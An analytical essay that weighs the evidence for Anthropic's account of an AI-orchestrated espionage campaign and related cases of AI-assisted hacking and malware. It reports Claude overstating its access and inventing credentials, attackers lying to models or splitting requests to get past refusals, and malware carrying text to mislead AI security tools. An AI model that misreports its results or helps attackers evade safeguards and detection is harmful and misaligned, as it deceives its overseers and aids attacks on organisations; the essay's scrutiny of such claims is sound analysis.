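AI might let an expert attack more targets, let a novice do what used to take an expert, or give attackers a technique that nobody had before. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes similar effects. It uses "throughput uplift" for greater scale and speed, and "capability uplift" for improved skills that let more people launch sophisticated attacks. It puts new threats from autonomous systems in a separate category, which is somewhat broader than new techniques.

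Most of the evidence about GTG-1002 concerns the speed and scale of the attackers' work. Klein told CyberScoop that the human operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically". Steven Adair, president of the security firm Volexity, had seen another China-backed group use language models to choose targets, write phishing emails and produce malware. He said in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) that AI was helping attackers "to do more, quicker".

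Nobody claims that GTG-1002 invented a technique. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that none of its new cases depended on an entirely novel technique either, although some attackers had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws. One of them had exploited an undocumented race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations, in the website software WordPress. Attackers have exploited race conditions for a long time, so the technique was not new.

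Both sides accept that the attackers used no new techniques, and much of the skeptical argument concludes from this that Claude added little. That conclusion follows only if the lack of new techniques also shows that Claude did little to increase how much attackers could do or to help novices.

### Ordinary tools and existing detections

Ars Technica pointed out that the open-source tools GTG-1002 used had existed for years and were easy for defenders to detect. A skeptic may ask what Claude contributed by running tools that anyone could download.

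Anthropic had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the group's small need for custom tools. In its view, this showed that cyber capabilities "increasingly derive from orchestration of commodity resources", which would let them spread quickly. Someone still has to read a free scanner's output and decide what to try next, and people with that skill are expensive. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that such costs have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups, and that the main danger of advanced AI is a collapse in those costs. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, similarly said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that the attacker had existing tools and used an AI agent to replace the human who would normally operate them.

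An experiment supports the idea that orchestration matters. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity. The study's own framework, ARTEMIS, outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The same model outscored only two of them in OpenAI's Codex, and came last overall in a simpler framework called CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task, but a second version of ARTEMIS, which used the same Claude model for its sub-agents, met no refusals and came second overall. These results also partly answer Tentler's doubt that attackers could get more out of the models than everyone else does.

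These results support Anthropic's view that a model can do much more with the right software around it. They also mean that some of the gain is due to the people who wrote GTG-1002's framework. A single operation is not enough to show that capabilities "increasingly" come from orchestration. That would require a comparison with earlier campaigns, including any in which people got similar results from public tools without AI.

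Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques in Anthropic's account were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A detection is a rule that raises an alarm when a known tool or technique appears on a network. It protects a victim only if it has been installed and someone responds before the intruder finishes. Mitchell agreed with Beaumont that there was nothing new to defend against, but added that defenders would have much less time to notice an attack. A security team that takes a day to investigate an alarm can still interrupt a week-long intrusion, but would be too late to stop breaches like those Anthropic later reported, which were completed in two to three hours.

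It is not known whether speed was decisive for GTG-1002. Anthropic has not said whether the victims' systems raised alarms or how quickly anyone responded. Ars Technica was right that the November account gave no indication that AI had made the attacks stealthier. The best evidence against Beaumont's point is a later case in the September 2026 report, involving a suspected Russian espionage group. Its agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Existing detections are less useful against such an attacker, but Anthropic did not report any such behaviour by GTG-1002.

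### A handful out of 30

Ars Technica questioned the value of removing so much human labour when so few attacks succeeded, and asked whether the group would have broken into more organisations with traditional methods. These are fair questions, but the November figures are not enough to answer them.

The Wall Street Journal put the number of successful intrusions at "as many as four". Four out of 30 is 13 percent, but neither Anthropic nor its critics offered a success rate for comparable human campaigns. GTG-1002 did well if state hackers usually get into 5 percent of such targets, but badly if they usually get into 40 percent. With so few targets, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 30 percent even if the 30 had been a random sample of possible targets. They were not, and Anthropic banned the accounts while the campaign was still under way, so the failures may include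 targets that Claude had scarcely begun to examine.

A useful comparison also needs similar targets. According to Anthropic, a single French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) used Claude against 42 organisations in the spring of 2026 and got inside at least 14, or a third. They were mostly political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Some were probably easier to break into than a major technology company, so the higher rate does not show that AI had become better at intrusion in the meantime.

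The success rate is in any case only one part of the harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate yearly damage from four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers call a higher probability of success "efficacy uplift" and a larger number of attacks "volume uplift". Using estimates from human experts and from language models standing in for experts, they found that AI increased the expected damage in seven of nine scenarios, and that no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The estimates are judgements, not observations of attacks, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

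Volume can make up for a low success rate. As an invented example, suppose one operator working without AI can attack three of these targets in a month and gets into 30 percent of them, an average of 0.9 intrusions. With Claude, the operator attacks 30 targets in a month and gets into four. The success rate falls by more than half, but the number of intrusions more than quadruples. Ten operators without AI would also attack 30 targets but would get into nine, so a group with ten operators to spare would have produced more intrusions with traditional methods.

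### The comparison with Metasploit

Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared AI's contribution to that of Metasploit and SEToolkit. Both tools were useful but, in the publication's view, had not meaningfully increased hackers' capabilities or the severity of their attacks. Metasploit is a free collection of ready-made exploits. The user picks one that fits the target, chooses what it should do once inside, and launches it. SEToolkit provides similar ready-made ways to deceive people, such as copying a login page to collect passwords.

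That view is also a claim about uplift, and it has the same gap, since nobody has observed how the years since Metasploit's release would have gone without it. Ars Technica also cites no data. The comparison is still useful because defenders can get the same tools as attackers, try them on their own systems and learn to recognise their traces. Each attacker may therefore gain from such a tool while the overall damage hardly changes.

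But Metasploit mostly saves its user the work of writing exploits. The user still has to interpret the results and choose the next step, which limits how many targets one person can handle. Claude did some of this work itself, in networks it had not seen before. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that tools like Claude bring speed and scale, but she wondered whether that was enough to make hackers prefer language models, despite their limitations, to other forms of automation.

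By September 2026, Anthropic had found several operations running on PentAGI, a hacking framework for AI agents that anyone can download, or on similar public software. These attackers didn't have to build their own framework, which Klein had called the hardest part of the November operation. In this respect, AI agents have become more like Metasploit. But Metasploit was popular too, so the popularity of AI agents doesn't show how much they add to attackers' abilities.

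### The ten-person estimate

Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken "a team of about 10 folks", and Graham gave the House subcommittees a similar figure. Neither explained how Anthropic had made the estimate.

The estimate doesn't specify how long ten people would have needed to do what Claude did, which might have been a week or three months. It also isn't clear whether the work would have taken ten people because there was too much for fewer, or because it required specialists in web software, databases and intelligence analysis, some of whom would have been idle much of the time. The estimate also doesn't mean that one person replaced ten, because GTG-1002 had engineers to build the framework and must have had more than one operator, since Anthropic mentions handovers between them.

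To test the estimate, researchers could recruit teams with similar skills and give each a copy of the same network. Some teams would use the framework with Claude, and others would use conventional software of their choice. The researchers would count the hours of human work each team needed to reach the same confirmed result, such as a stolen database, including a share of the hours spent building the framework. They could then vary the size of the conventional teams until one matched the speed of a single operator using Claude.

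The study by Lin and colleagues is the closest thing to such a test, and its results could support either side. The better version of ARTEMIS scored higher than nine of the ten professionals, and some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. But the ten professionals together found 49 different valid flaws, while that version of ARTEMIS found nine. Each flaw was usually found by only one or two of the professionals, so as a team they found far more than ARTEMIS or any one member did.

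An intruder doesn't need to find as many vulnerabilities as a company that wants to fix them all, since one way in may be enough. GTG-1002 may also have run many more instances of Claude at once than ARTEMIS ran sub-agents, which averaged fewer than three. Lin and colleagues compared AI alone with people alone, whereas uplift is the difference between people with AI and the same people without it. Klein's estimate is plausible as a measure of how much tactical work the group did, but much less convincing as a measure of how many intrusions or secrets it gained.

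### What Claude's false results cost

Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes said it had gained access to an internal system when it had not. It "would exaggerate its access and capabilities", which made human review necessary. Anthropic did not publish an error rate, and its two November accounts differ in tone. Anthropic says in the full report that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings, and in the shorter post that Claude "occasionally" invented credentials or passed off public information as secret.

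Anthropic said that Claude occasionally fabricated data, but that its investigators had validated a handful of intrusions. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, overstated this admission in *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. According to its summary, Anthropic had conceded that Claude may well have hallucinated the information it supposedly stole. The false results are better evidence that the operation took a lot of work to supervise than that it didn't happen.

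A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly checking uses up the time Claude saves. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to work through one target without AI. With Claude, the expert spends only half an hour on instructions and approvals, but also has to check the 20 findings Claude reports for each target.

| Time to check one finding | Expert's time per target | Targets covered, compared with no AI |
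|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 20 times as many |
| 1.5 minutes | 1 hour | 10 times as many |
| 15 minutes | 5.5 hours | 1.8 times as many |
| 30 minutes | 10.5 hours | Slightly fewer |

In this example, one operator can do the work of ten only if checking a finding takes a minute and a half on average, which is realistic only if software does most of the checking.

The expert has to check every finding, because true and false ones look alike until they are checked. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 82 percent of the findings from the better version of ARTEMIS were valid, compared with 55 percent from the other version, even though the framework includes a module that verifies findings before submitting them. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. If each check took 15 minutes, an expert with 20 findings would spend a little under an hour on false ones from the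 better version and two and a quarter hours on those from the other.

An attacker can save time by checking only the findings that would be most valuable if true, but may then discard a real way in. Trying a false credential on the victim's system may also alert the defenders, because the login will fail. Models that make fewer mistakes would help attackers because each finding would be more likely to be real and the operator could safely check fewer of them.

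### The ransomware seller

A well-resourced group like GTG-1002 can probably hack without Claude, so Claude mainly let it do more in the same time. The November case is therefore poor evidence for Anthropic's claim that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out similar attacks, especially since skilled people had to build the framework and check the results.

Anthropic's August 2025 report has a better example, a criminal in the United Kingdom, labelled GTG-5004, who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. In the accompanying post, Anthropic describes the seller as having "only basic coding skills". From at least January 2025, the seller advertised the ransomware on criminal forums for $400, a full kit with a control panel for managing victims for $800, and a tool for disguising programs from antivirus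 software for $1,200. The ransomware encrypted the first 256 kilobytes of each file, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, and used several methods to avoid security software.

Anthropic says the seller did not appear capable of writing the encryption or the evasion code without Claude. If so, Claude gave the seller a new ability, which is a greater change than making an expert faster. This gain depended little on Claude acting autonomously, since Anthropic describes the software improving step by step as the seller directed Claude.

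Anthropic inferred that the ransomware seller lacked skill from the seller's reliance on Claude, but people also rely on AI for things they could do themselves. In the same report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Anthropic presumably had other reasons to think the ransomware seller unskilled, such as the seller's questions, but it published no conversations from the case.

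Without Claude, the seller might still have copied existing code, hired a programmer or resold somebody else's kit. Even the control group in the biology experiment had access to the internet, and a fair test of novice criminals would allow the same. Anthropic says the packages were sold to other criminals, but does not report how many people bought them or name any organisation that lost files to them. The case is good evidence that AI can help a weak programmer produce working malware, but weaker evidence that this led to more ransomware attacks.

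### Easterly's questions

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the November campaign. But in a LinkedIn post the next day, which CyberScoop quoted, she listed what readers still did not know, starting with which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

She also wanted to know how the chains of agents operated, where the model hallucinated, how often humans had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Klein's interviews included examples of false results, but not how often they occurred. With an error rate and the time spent on each check, readers could replace the invented numbers in the calculation above and see whether one operator could have done the work of ten.

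Easterly asked for prompts, code samples, failures and "friction points", arguing that defenders learn from such details. Anthropic's two worked examples both describe successful attacks, although most attempts failed. A similar account of a failed attack, with times, would show where Claude got stuck and how much work the operators put in before giving up.

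## Whether outsiders can check the account

Easterly asked how the attack worked. Other critics asked whether anyone outside Anthropic could test the account. Security companies have long published threat reports, and these critics compared Anthropic's report with what those usually contain.

### What a threat report usually contains

A conventional threat report lists indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses or file fingerprints, that let others look for the same attacker. Many companies log the outside addresses their machines have contacted. They can search those logs for an address the report says the attackers used, and a match is a good reason to investigate. A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, so a company can look for a malicious program without having a copy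 of it, though even a small change to the program changes its hash.

A security researcher who writes as djnn described what else a threat report usually contains in a post on 16 November 2025, which The Stack quoted at length. The list includes the attackers' tools, the addresses and dates of any phishing emails, recommendations for defenders, and the attackers' techniques, based on MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Readers can also look up a file's hash on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files and keeps samples of them. djnn found none of this in Anthropic's report, and said that little of the report was verifiable and that it "smells like bullshit".

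That was slightly too harsh, since Anthropic did provide some of the usual contents in a vague form.

| Usual content | What outsiders can do with it | What Anthropic published in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Server addresses and domain names | Search their own logs for the attackers | None |
| File hashes and samples | Find and study malicious files | None, and no code from Claude's exploits |
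| Names of tools | Learn which traces to look for | Claude Code and MCP by name, the hacking tools only by type |
| Flaws exploited | Check whether their own software has them | One general class of flaw, no product |
| Techniques matched to a catalogue | Compare the group with others | Six phases described in prose |
| Victims | Ask them what happened | Sectors and a rough number |
| Dates | Narrow a search | Detection in mid-September and a ten-day investigation |
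| Advice for defenders | Change their defences | A general suggestion to try AI in security work |

An AI developer could have filled in at least one more row, the one matching attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK. OpenAI had done this in a threat report the month before, as The Stack pointed out. Anthropic later did it for GTG-1002 in the study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues.

The usual contents would still not answer every question about this campaign. djnn asked how a response team is supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network, and a list of addresses would not explain that. Tentler wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic's logs of the operators' instructions and Claude's commands are the only records that could show whether the operators or Claude made each decision.

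### Whether the missing indicators matter

Beaumont told his LinkedIn readers that the report contained nothing they could act on, because it had no indicators. On Mastodon he repeated his point about existing detections and concluded that the operational impact "should likely be zero", as Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* reported. The two complaints are in tension, because defenders lose little by not having the indicators if existing detections are enough.

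Publishing some indicators would mostly produce false alarms. The hash of a free network scanner, for example, would match the copy on the laptop of every penetration tester who uses it. But a group that uses only public tools still needs its own servers. In Anthropic's break-in example, Claude confirmed that an exploit worked when the target sent a response to a listening tool. If that tool ran on a server the group controlled, the target's logs may have recorded the server's address. Publishing that address would have let any organisation check whether it had been among the roughly 30 targets.

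Attackers can also abandon a server within days, and Anthropic published its report two months after detecting the group. Old addresses do little to block new attacks, but companies still publish them because defenders can search past logs for them. Microsoft (2026), which reported on a Russian campaign at the end of July 2026, listed an address first seen in February.

Klein responded to the critics by saying that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with the company. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. The article doesn't give his reason, but one possibility is that some traces would have identified victims.

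Private sharing protects the organisations that receive the indicators and, if they are security vendors, their customers. A hospital or small ministry that is neither a recipient nor a customer gets no protection. Readers who want evidence also gain little unless a recipient says publicly what it found.

Even a full list of indicators would not have settled the central dispute, because a scan looks much the same whether Claude or a person ordered it. A victim that found the group's address in its logs would know that the intrusion was real, but not how much of it Claude had directed. Publishing Anthropic's logs would settle more, but they contain stolen data and working exploits. Anthropic could instead let an outside investigator read them in confidence and publish the conclusions. No such review of GTG-1002 seems to have taken place.

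### The attribution to China

In its November publications, Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group but gave no evidence for this. Klein gave some to CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets closely matched what China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, would have wanted. The operators also worked office hours, took weekends off and paused during a Chinese holiday, which pointed to China. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not reveal.

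The strength of the infrastructure evidence depends on what overlapped. A server that only one earlier group had used would be strong evidence, but a commercial proxy network, which relays traffic to hide its origin, would be much weaker. Anthropic itself noted in September 2026 that a variety of organisations often use the same proxy networks. The targets are better evidence that a government was involved, since a criminal has less use for secrets from several countries' agencies, but other governments would want many of the same secrets.

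Office hours narrow the time zone, but China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. They also suggest a salaried team, which could work for a private company. The holiday would be more specific evidence, but Klein did not name it, and China had no national public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025. Either the group was using Claude outside the September weeks Anthropic has described, or Klein meant a lesser occasion. An attacker could fake all these patterns, although keeping up a false timetable for weeks would be tedious. Together the clues make China a reasonable conclusion, but outsiders cannot tell whether they justify high confidence.

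Anthropic's wording of the attribution changed. The full report first stated it as fact, while Anthropic's shorter post of the same day said that the company assessed it "with high confidence". On 17 November the company changed the full report to match. The qualified wording had been public from the start, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) had quoted it on 14 November, so the change need not mean that Anthropic had become less confident. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic used a still weaker phrase for the same operation, "suspected state-sponsored campaign". That may only be the company's general style, since it also uses "suspected" for the state groups in that report.

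Tiffany Saade of Cisco thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude. She told CyberScoop that such a group has access to private models in China, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are far better equipped to catch misuse than the makers of open-source models. She said that in the group's position, she would have built something in-house. She suspected that the group wanted Anthropic to catch it, to show the US government what China's hackers could do. The security researcher known as the Grugq jokingly asked why China's hackers have to use Anthropic if China is doing so well in AI.

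GTG-1002 may have used Claude because it was better at the job than Chinese models. Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's reasoning and train its own models on it. If so, even a company with its own Chinese models had reason to use Claude. Being caught also did GTG-1002 fairly little harm. It lost its accounts and probably some of its access to victims, but it exposed few secret tools because it had used mostly public ones.

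Nothing public supports the theory that GTG-1002 was sending a message. The group hid its connection to Claude behind a disguised network and lied to the model about its purpose, as a group trying to avoid detection would. A staged operation might have looked the same, so the theory is hard to rule out, but the evidence can be explained without that extra motive.

Anthropic's account of what Claude did could be right even if the attribution turned out to be wrong, because the company read the commands in its own records, regardless of who sent them.

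### Anthropic's interest in the story

Daniel Card, a cybersecurity professional, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic did have something to gain from the story. It sells Claude, and an account in which Claude does the work of ten hackers advertises Claude's abilities. It also wants defenders to use Claude. In the full report, Anthropic recommends AI for detecting threats and responding to incidents, and says its investigators used Claude extensively on this case. The company also argues for regulation, which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw as the report's real purpose.

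Anthropic's report includes admissions that a marketing department might have left out. Anthropic says that spies used Claude against governments and got past its safeguards. It also raises the question of why it should keep releasing such models, and answers that defenders need the same abilities. The admission of misuse is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because it implies that Claude is good enough for spies. The statement that Claude frequently overstated its results is much harder to read as advertising.

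Anthropic would have had the same reasons to publish a true story as an exaggerated one, so its interest in publishing is not evidence for either. To invent the whole campaign, it would have had to deceive the authorities, the organisations it notified, the partners who received its indicators and two House subcommittees, and any of them might have exposed it. Describing a real campaign in the most dramatic terms carries much less risk, so any exaggeration is likely to be in details such as the word "unprecedented", the estimate of 80 to 90 percent, and the choice of two successful attacks as examples. Anthropic also overstated the request rate and had to correct it, but one mistake is not enough to show a pattern.

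A company's record is better evidence of whether its claims are reliable than its motives are. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, examined Clinton's example and pointed out that Opus had apparently invented both the bug and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. The episode is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's claims about what its models can do. Heelan could catch the problem because Clinton had published an example that others could examine, and the November report includes no such example.

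### Sources that repeat and sources that confirm

A second source confirms a claim only if it has evidence that did not come from the first. Much of the apparent support for the November account lacks such evidence. For example, MITRE's ATT&CK entry for the campaign, C0062, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques and cites Anthropic's report as the source for every one.

MITRE's entry appears to contain details that Anthropic never gave. It describes stolen data leaving the victims' networks "over Claude", but Anthropic did not say how the data left. It also classifies the group's testing machines as compromised servers, though Anthropic did not say who owned them. Readers could easily mistake these details for independent findings.

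Other references also rely on information from Anthropic. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malware, cites Anthropic's own report for GTG-1002. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches includes some results from Guru and colleagues, but these come from Anthropic's records of the accounts it banned.

No victim, government agency or security firm appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own data. This is only weak evidence against the account, because organisations breached by spies seldom disclose it, and information-sharing agreements often limit what partners may publish.

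Good confirmation would probably have to come from a company that sees the victims' side. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a suspected China-linked group it calls UTA0388. According to The Stack, Volexity had high confidence that the group used language models, but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it. It based this judgment on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on decisions that made no sense. Volexity inferred the use of AI from attacks it could see. Anthropic could see the AI use directly, but had to infer much of what happened to the victims. An account would be far easier to trust if both kinds of company described the same attackers.

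### Two claims that outside checks changed

Outside checks changed two other well-known claims about AI and hacking in 2025, both about ransomware. On 27 August 2025 ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used a freely available language model to write malicious scripts as it ran, and decided from prepared prompts whether to steal or encrypt files. ESET had found the code on VirusTotal. CyberScoop reported that the company knew nothing about its origin except that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

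The uploaders were researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. They had built the program, which they called Ransomware 3.0, to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion began when they uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET learned, two days after its announcement, that PromptLock was "not actual malware".

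That overstates ESET's mistake, since the company had called PromptLock a proof of concept in its first announcement. In an updated statement printed in Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), ESET said that its findings "remain valid" and that this was still the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program was now known to come from a university rather than from criminals, so it was evidence of what a model could do, but not that anyone was doing it to real victims.

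The second claim did not hold up. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an MIT Sloan School of Management working paper from April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed that 80 percent of ransomware attacks were AI-driven. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. Few security researchers seem to have paid attention to the paper until the autumn. Then, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked its methods.

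The paper cited advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as evidence, but Gooding (2025) noted that none of them mentioned AI. This was the most damaging criticism and the easiest to check. Techzine reported that MIT removed the paper from its website and announced that a revised version was coming.

ESET and Safe Security both sell security products, so both had an interest in alarming news about ransomware. ESET's technical findings held up, but the MIT paper's main figure did not. Readers could not have predicted this from the companies' commercial interests. To check the claims, they needed a file that its makers could recognise and citations that anyone could look up. Anthropic's November report provides neither, so the lack of a refutation is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

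### The Russian campaign of 2026

Outsiders can much better check a case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, that of GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group whose agents rewrote its malware to escape detection. The group used Claude at every stage of attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic names seven pieces of malware, gives one operator's alias and lists indicators. It also links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

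Microsoft had published an account of part of this activity on 31 July, about six weeks before Anthropic's report. Since early May 2026, it had watched the group tamper with hotel Wi-Fi traffic and send guests to fake sign-in pages or fake software updates, a campaign Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft listed four domain names, six server addresses and two file hashes as indicators, each with the date it was first seen, and published searches that other companies could run on their own logs. ReliaQuest, another security firm, had reported some of the same activity a week earlier.

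The two accounts also agree in their details. Anthropic lists a Windows program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service" and reported to a control panel called CloudSync Console. Both companies describe malware that stops a victim's security software from receiving updates. They also describe device code phishing, in which attackers get a victim to enter a code on a genuine Microsoft page, which signs the attackers in to the victim's account.

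Microsoft's confirmation is not wholly independent, because the company thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting, which may well include Microsoft's. But Microsoft had its own view of the hotel networks and the infected machines, and any company can search its records for the 12 indicators, so the evidence that these intrusions happened does not depend on Anthropic's word.

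Microsoft's evidence about the AI is thinner. Microsoft says the group used AI to support a significant portion of its operations, but does not make clear how much of this it learned from the AI developers. Its own technical evidence is a password-stealing program whose code contained full comments explaining each choice, including how to avoid particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft concludes from the style of the comments that the author "might have leveraged" AI to write the program. The comments are consistent with Anthropic's more striking claim that agents did the rewriting by themselves, but a programmer with an AI assistant could also have produced them. Anthropic's records are still the main evidence of the agents' part in the work.

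## How typical the campaign was

Even if outsiders had confirmed every detail of the GTG-1002 campaign, they would have shown only that AI agents can break into real organisations, not how often attackers use them this way. To estimate the share of intrusions that agents carry out, researchers need to count intrusions with and without them in a sample that favours neither.

Threat reports are much better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it happens. They describe a few operations closely, and one real example is enough to show that something is possible, so it hardly matters how the company picked it. An estimate of frequency depends heavily on how the cases were chosen. If 1,000 groups had used Claude for hacking in 2025, Anthropic could have published the same report about GTG-1002 whether three or 300 of them worked the same way.

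### What an AI developer misses

An AI developer sees only what people do on its own service. Many attackers use several models, so a developer may see only part of their activity. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI says it increasingly caught attackers who appeared to combine models. One Chinese-language group asked ChatGPT about automating its phishing further with DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. OpenAI could not tell whether the group went ahead.

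When an attacker runs a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer receives no record of what they do with it. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions China-linked accounts whose users were setting up DeepSeek locally. OpenAI knew about this only because those users had asked ChatGPT for help. Developers' reports are therefore likely to miss the most careful attackers, who have the best reasons to keep their work off an American company's servers. It is unknown whether those attackers gave their models more or less autonomy than GTG-1002 did.

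Attackers can also hide on a service that does keep records. Software usually connects to a commercial model with an API key, a code that identifies the paying customer. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says the French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Anthropic cannot count similar campaigns that it did not notice.

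The company publishes only some of the operations it detects, and is more likely to publish those that are large, new or unusually autonomous. Published cases will therefore make attackers look more autonomous than they are on average. A company that improves its detection methods will also find more serious misuse, even if attackers do what they did the year before.

### OpenAI's reports of June and October 2025

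OpenAI's two reports describe much more ordinary uses of AI than Anthropic's November report does. In June, the company described a Russian-speaking malware developer whose operation it named ScopeCreep. The developer hid malicious code in a copy of a popular video-game tool. When someone ran the copy, the malware stole passwords and login cookies from the browser and alerted the developer over the messaging service Telegram. The developer used ChatGPT to help write and debug the code. The malware was probably in circulation, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely.

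The June report also covers accounts that OpenAI linked to two known Chinese hacking groups. The users asked for help with scripts to guess passwords and scan servers, and with setting up their own infrastructure. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them abilities they could not have got from public sources.

One of these users was researching a method closer to GTG-1002's. The user planned to have ChatGPT or DeepSeek read the results of a network scan and write the next commands, then to send the output of those commands back to the model and repeat. GTG-1002 later used Claude in this same loop. OpenAI mentions scripts for AI-assisted penetration testing but does not describe an attack that used them. At least one China-linked hacker was interested in the idea by June 2025, three months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign.

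In October, OpenAI reported three more groups of accounts, whose users wrote in Russian, Korean and Chinese. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the Russian-language users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. The Chinese-language users wrote phishing emails and worked on malware. OpenAI called their development work typical of a "technically competent but unsophisticated actor". For example, they discussed fine points of encrypting their traffic but protected it with a simple key that never changed.

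The Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts overlapped with UTA0388, a group that Volexity had identified from its attacks. In at least one case, the email address used to register an account reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI and Volexity had therefore probably found the same group from different evidence. GTG-1002 lacks this kind of confirmation. The activity they confirmed was also much less dramatic. According to OpenAI, the group mainly wanted "incremental efficiency in existing workflows".

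### Google's survey of malware that uses AI

Eight days before Anthropic's announcement, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported "a new operational phase of AI abuse" and listed five malware programs. The group, which tracks hackers for Google, can read records of how people misuse Gemini, Google's model. It also studies malware found elsewhere, so it can notice attacks that rely on other companies' models.

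| Program | What the AI is for | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | None; it contains text meant to mislead AI security products | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini rewrites the program's code to avoid antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes ransomware scripts as the program runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | A Qwen model writes commands that collect documents | Observed in operations |
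| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer search for passwords and keys | Observed in operations |

Of the five, only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT used a model and had appeared in real operations. The Russian state hackers known as APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Disguised as an image generator, it requested one-line Windows commands from a Qwen model hosted on the platform Hugging Face, then ran them without checking them. The commands gathered information about the computer and copied documents into one folder. Google called this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. This was new, but very little was left to the model, and a programmer could have written the commands into the malware in advance.

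Critics said the programs worked poorly. Tony Gee told Assured Intelligence (2025) that Gemini lacks the knowledge to evade antivirus software, "so in short, PromptFlux doesn't work". Google had largely conceded this, saying that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's network or device and that its author had disabled the code that would have replaced the program with a new version written by Gemini.

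Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 expected PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT to have "limited to no impact" on defenders for now. He noted that more than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK, but this is weaker evidence than he suggested, since the others presumably missed it. A better reason not to worry about PROMPTLOCK is that it was the New York University prototype that ESET had found in August. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* nevertheless presents Google's survey as confirmation that attackers were now building similar malware.

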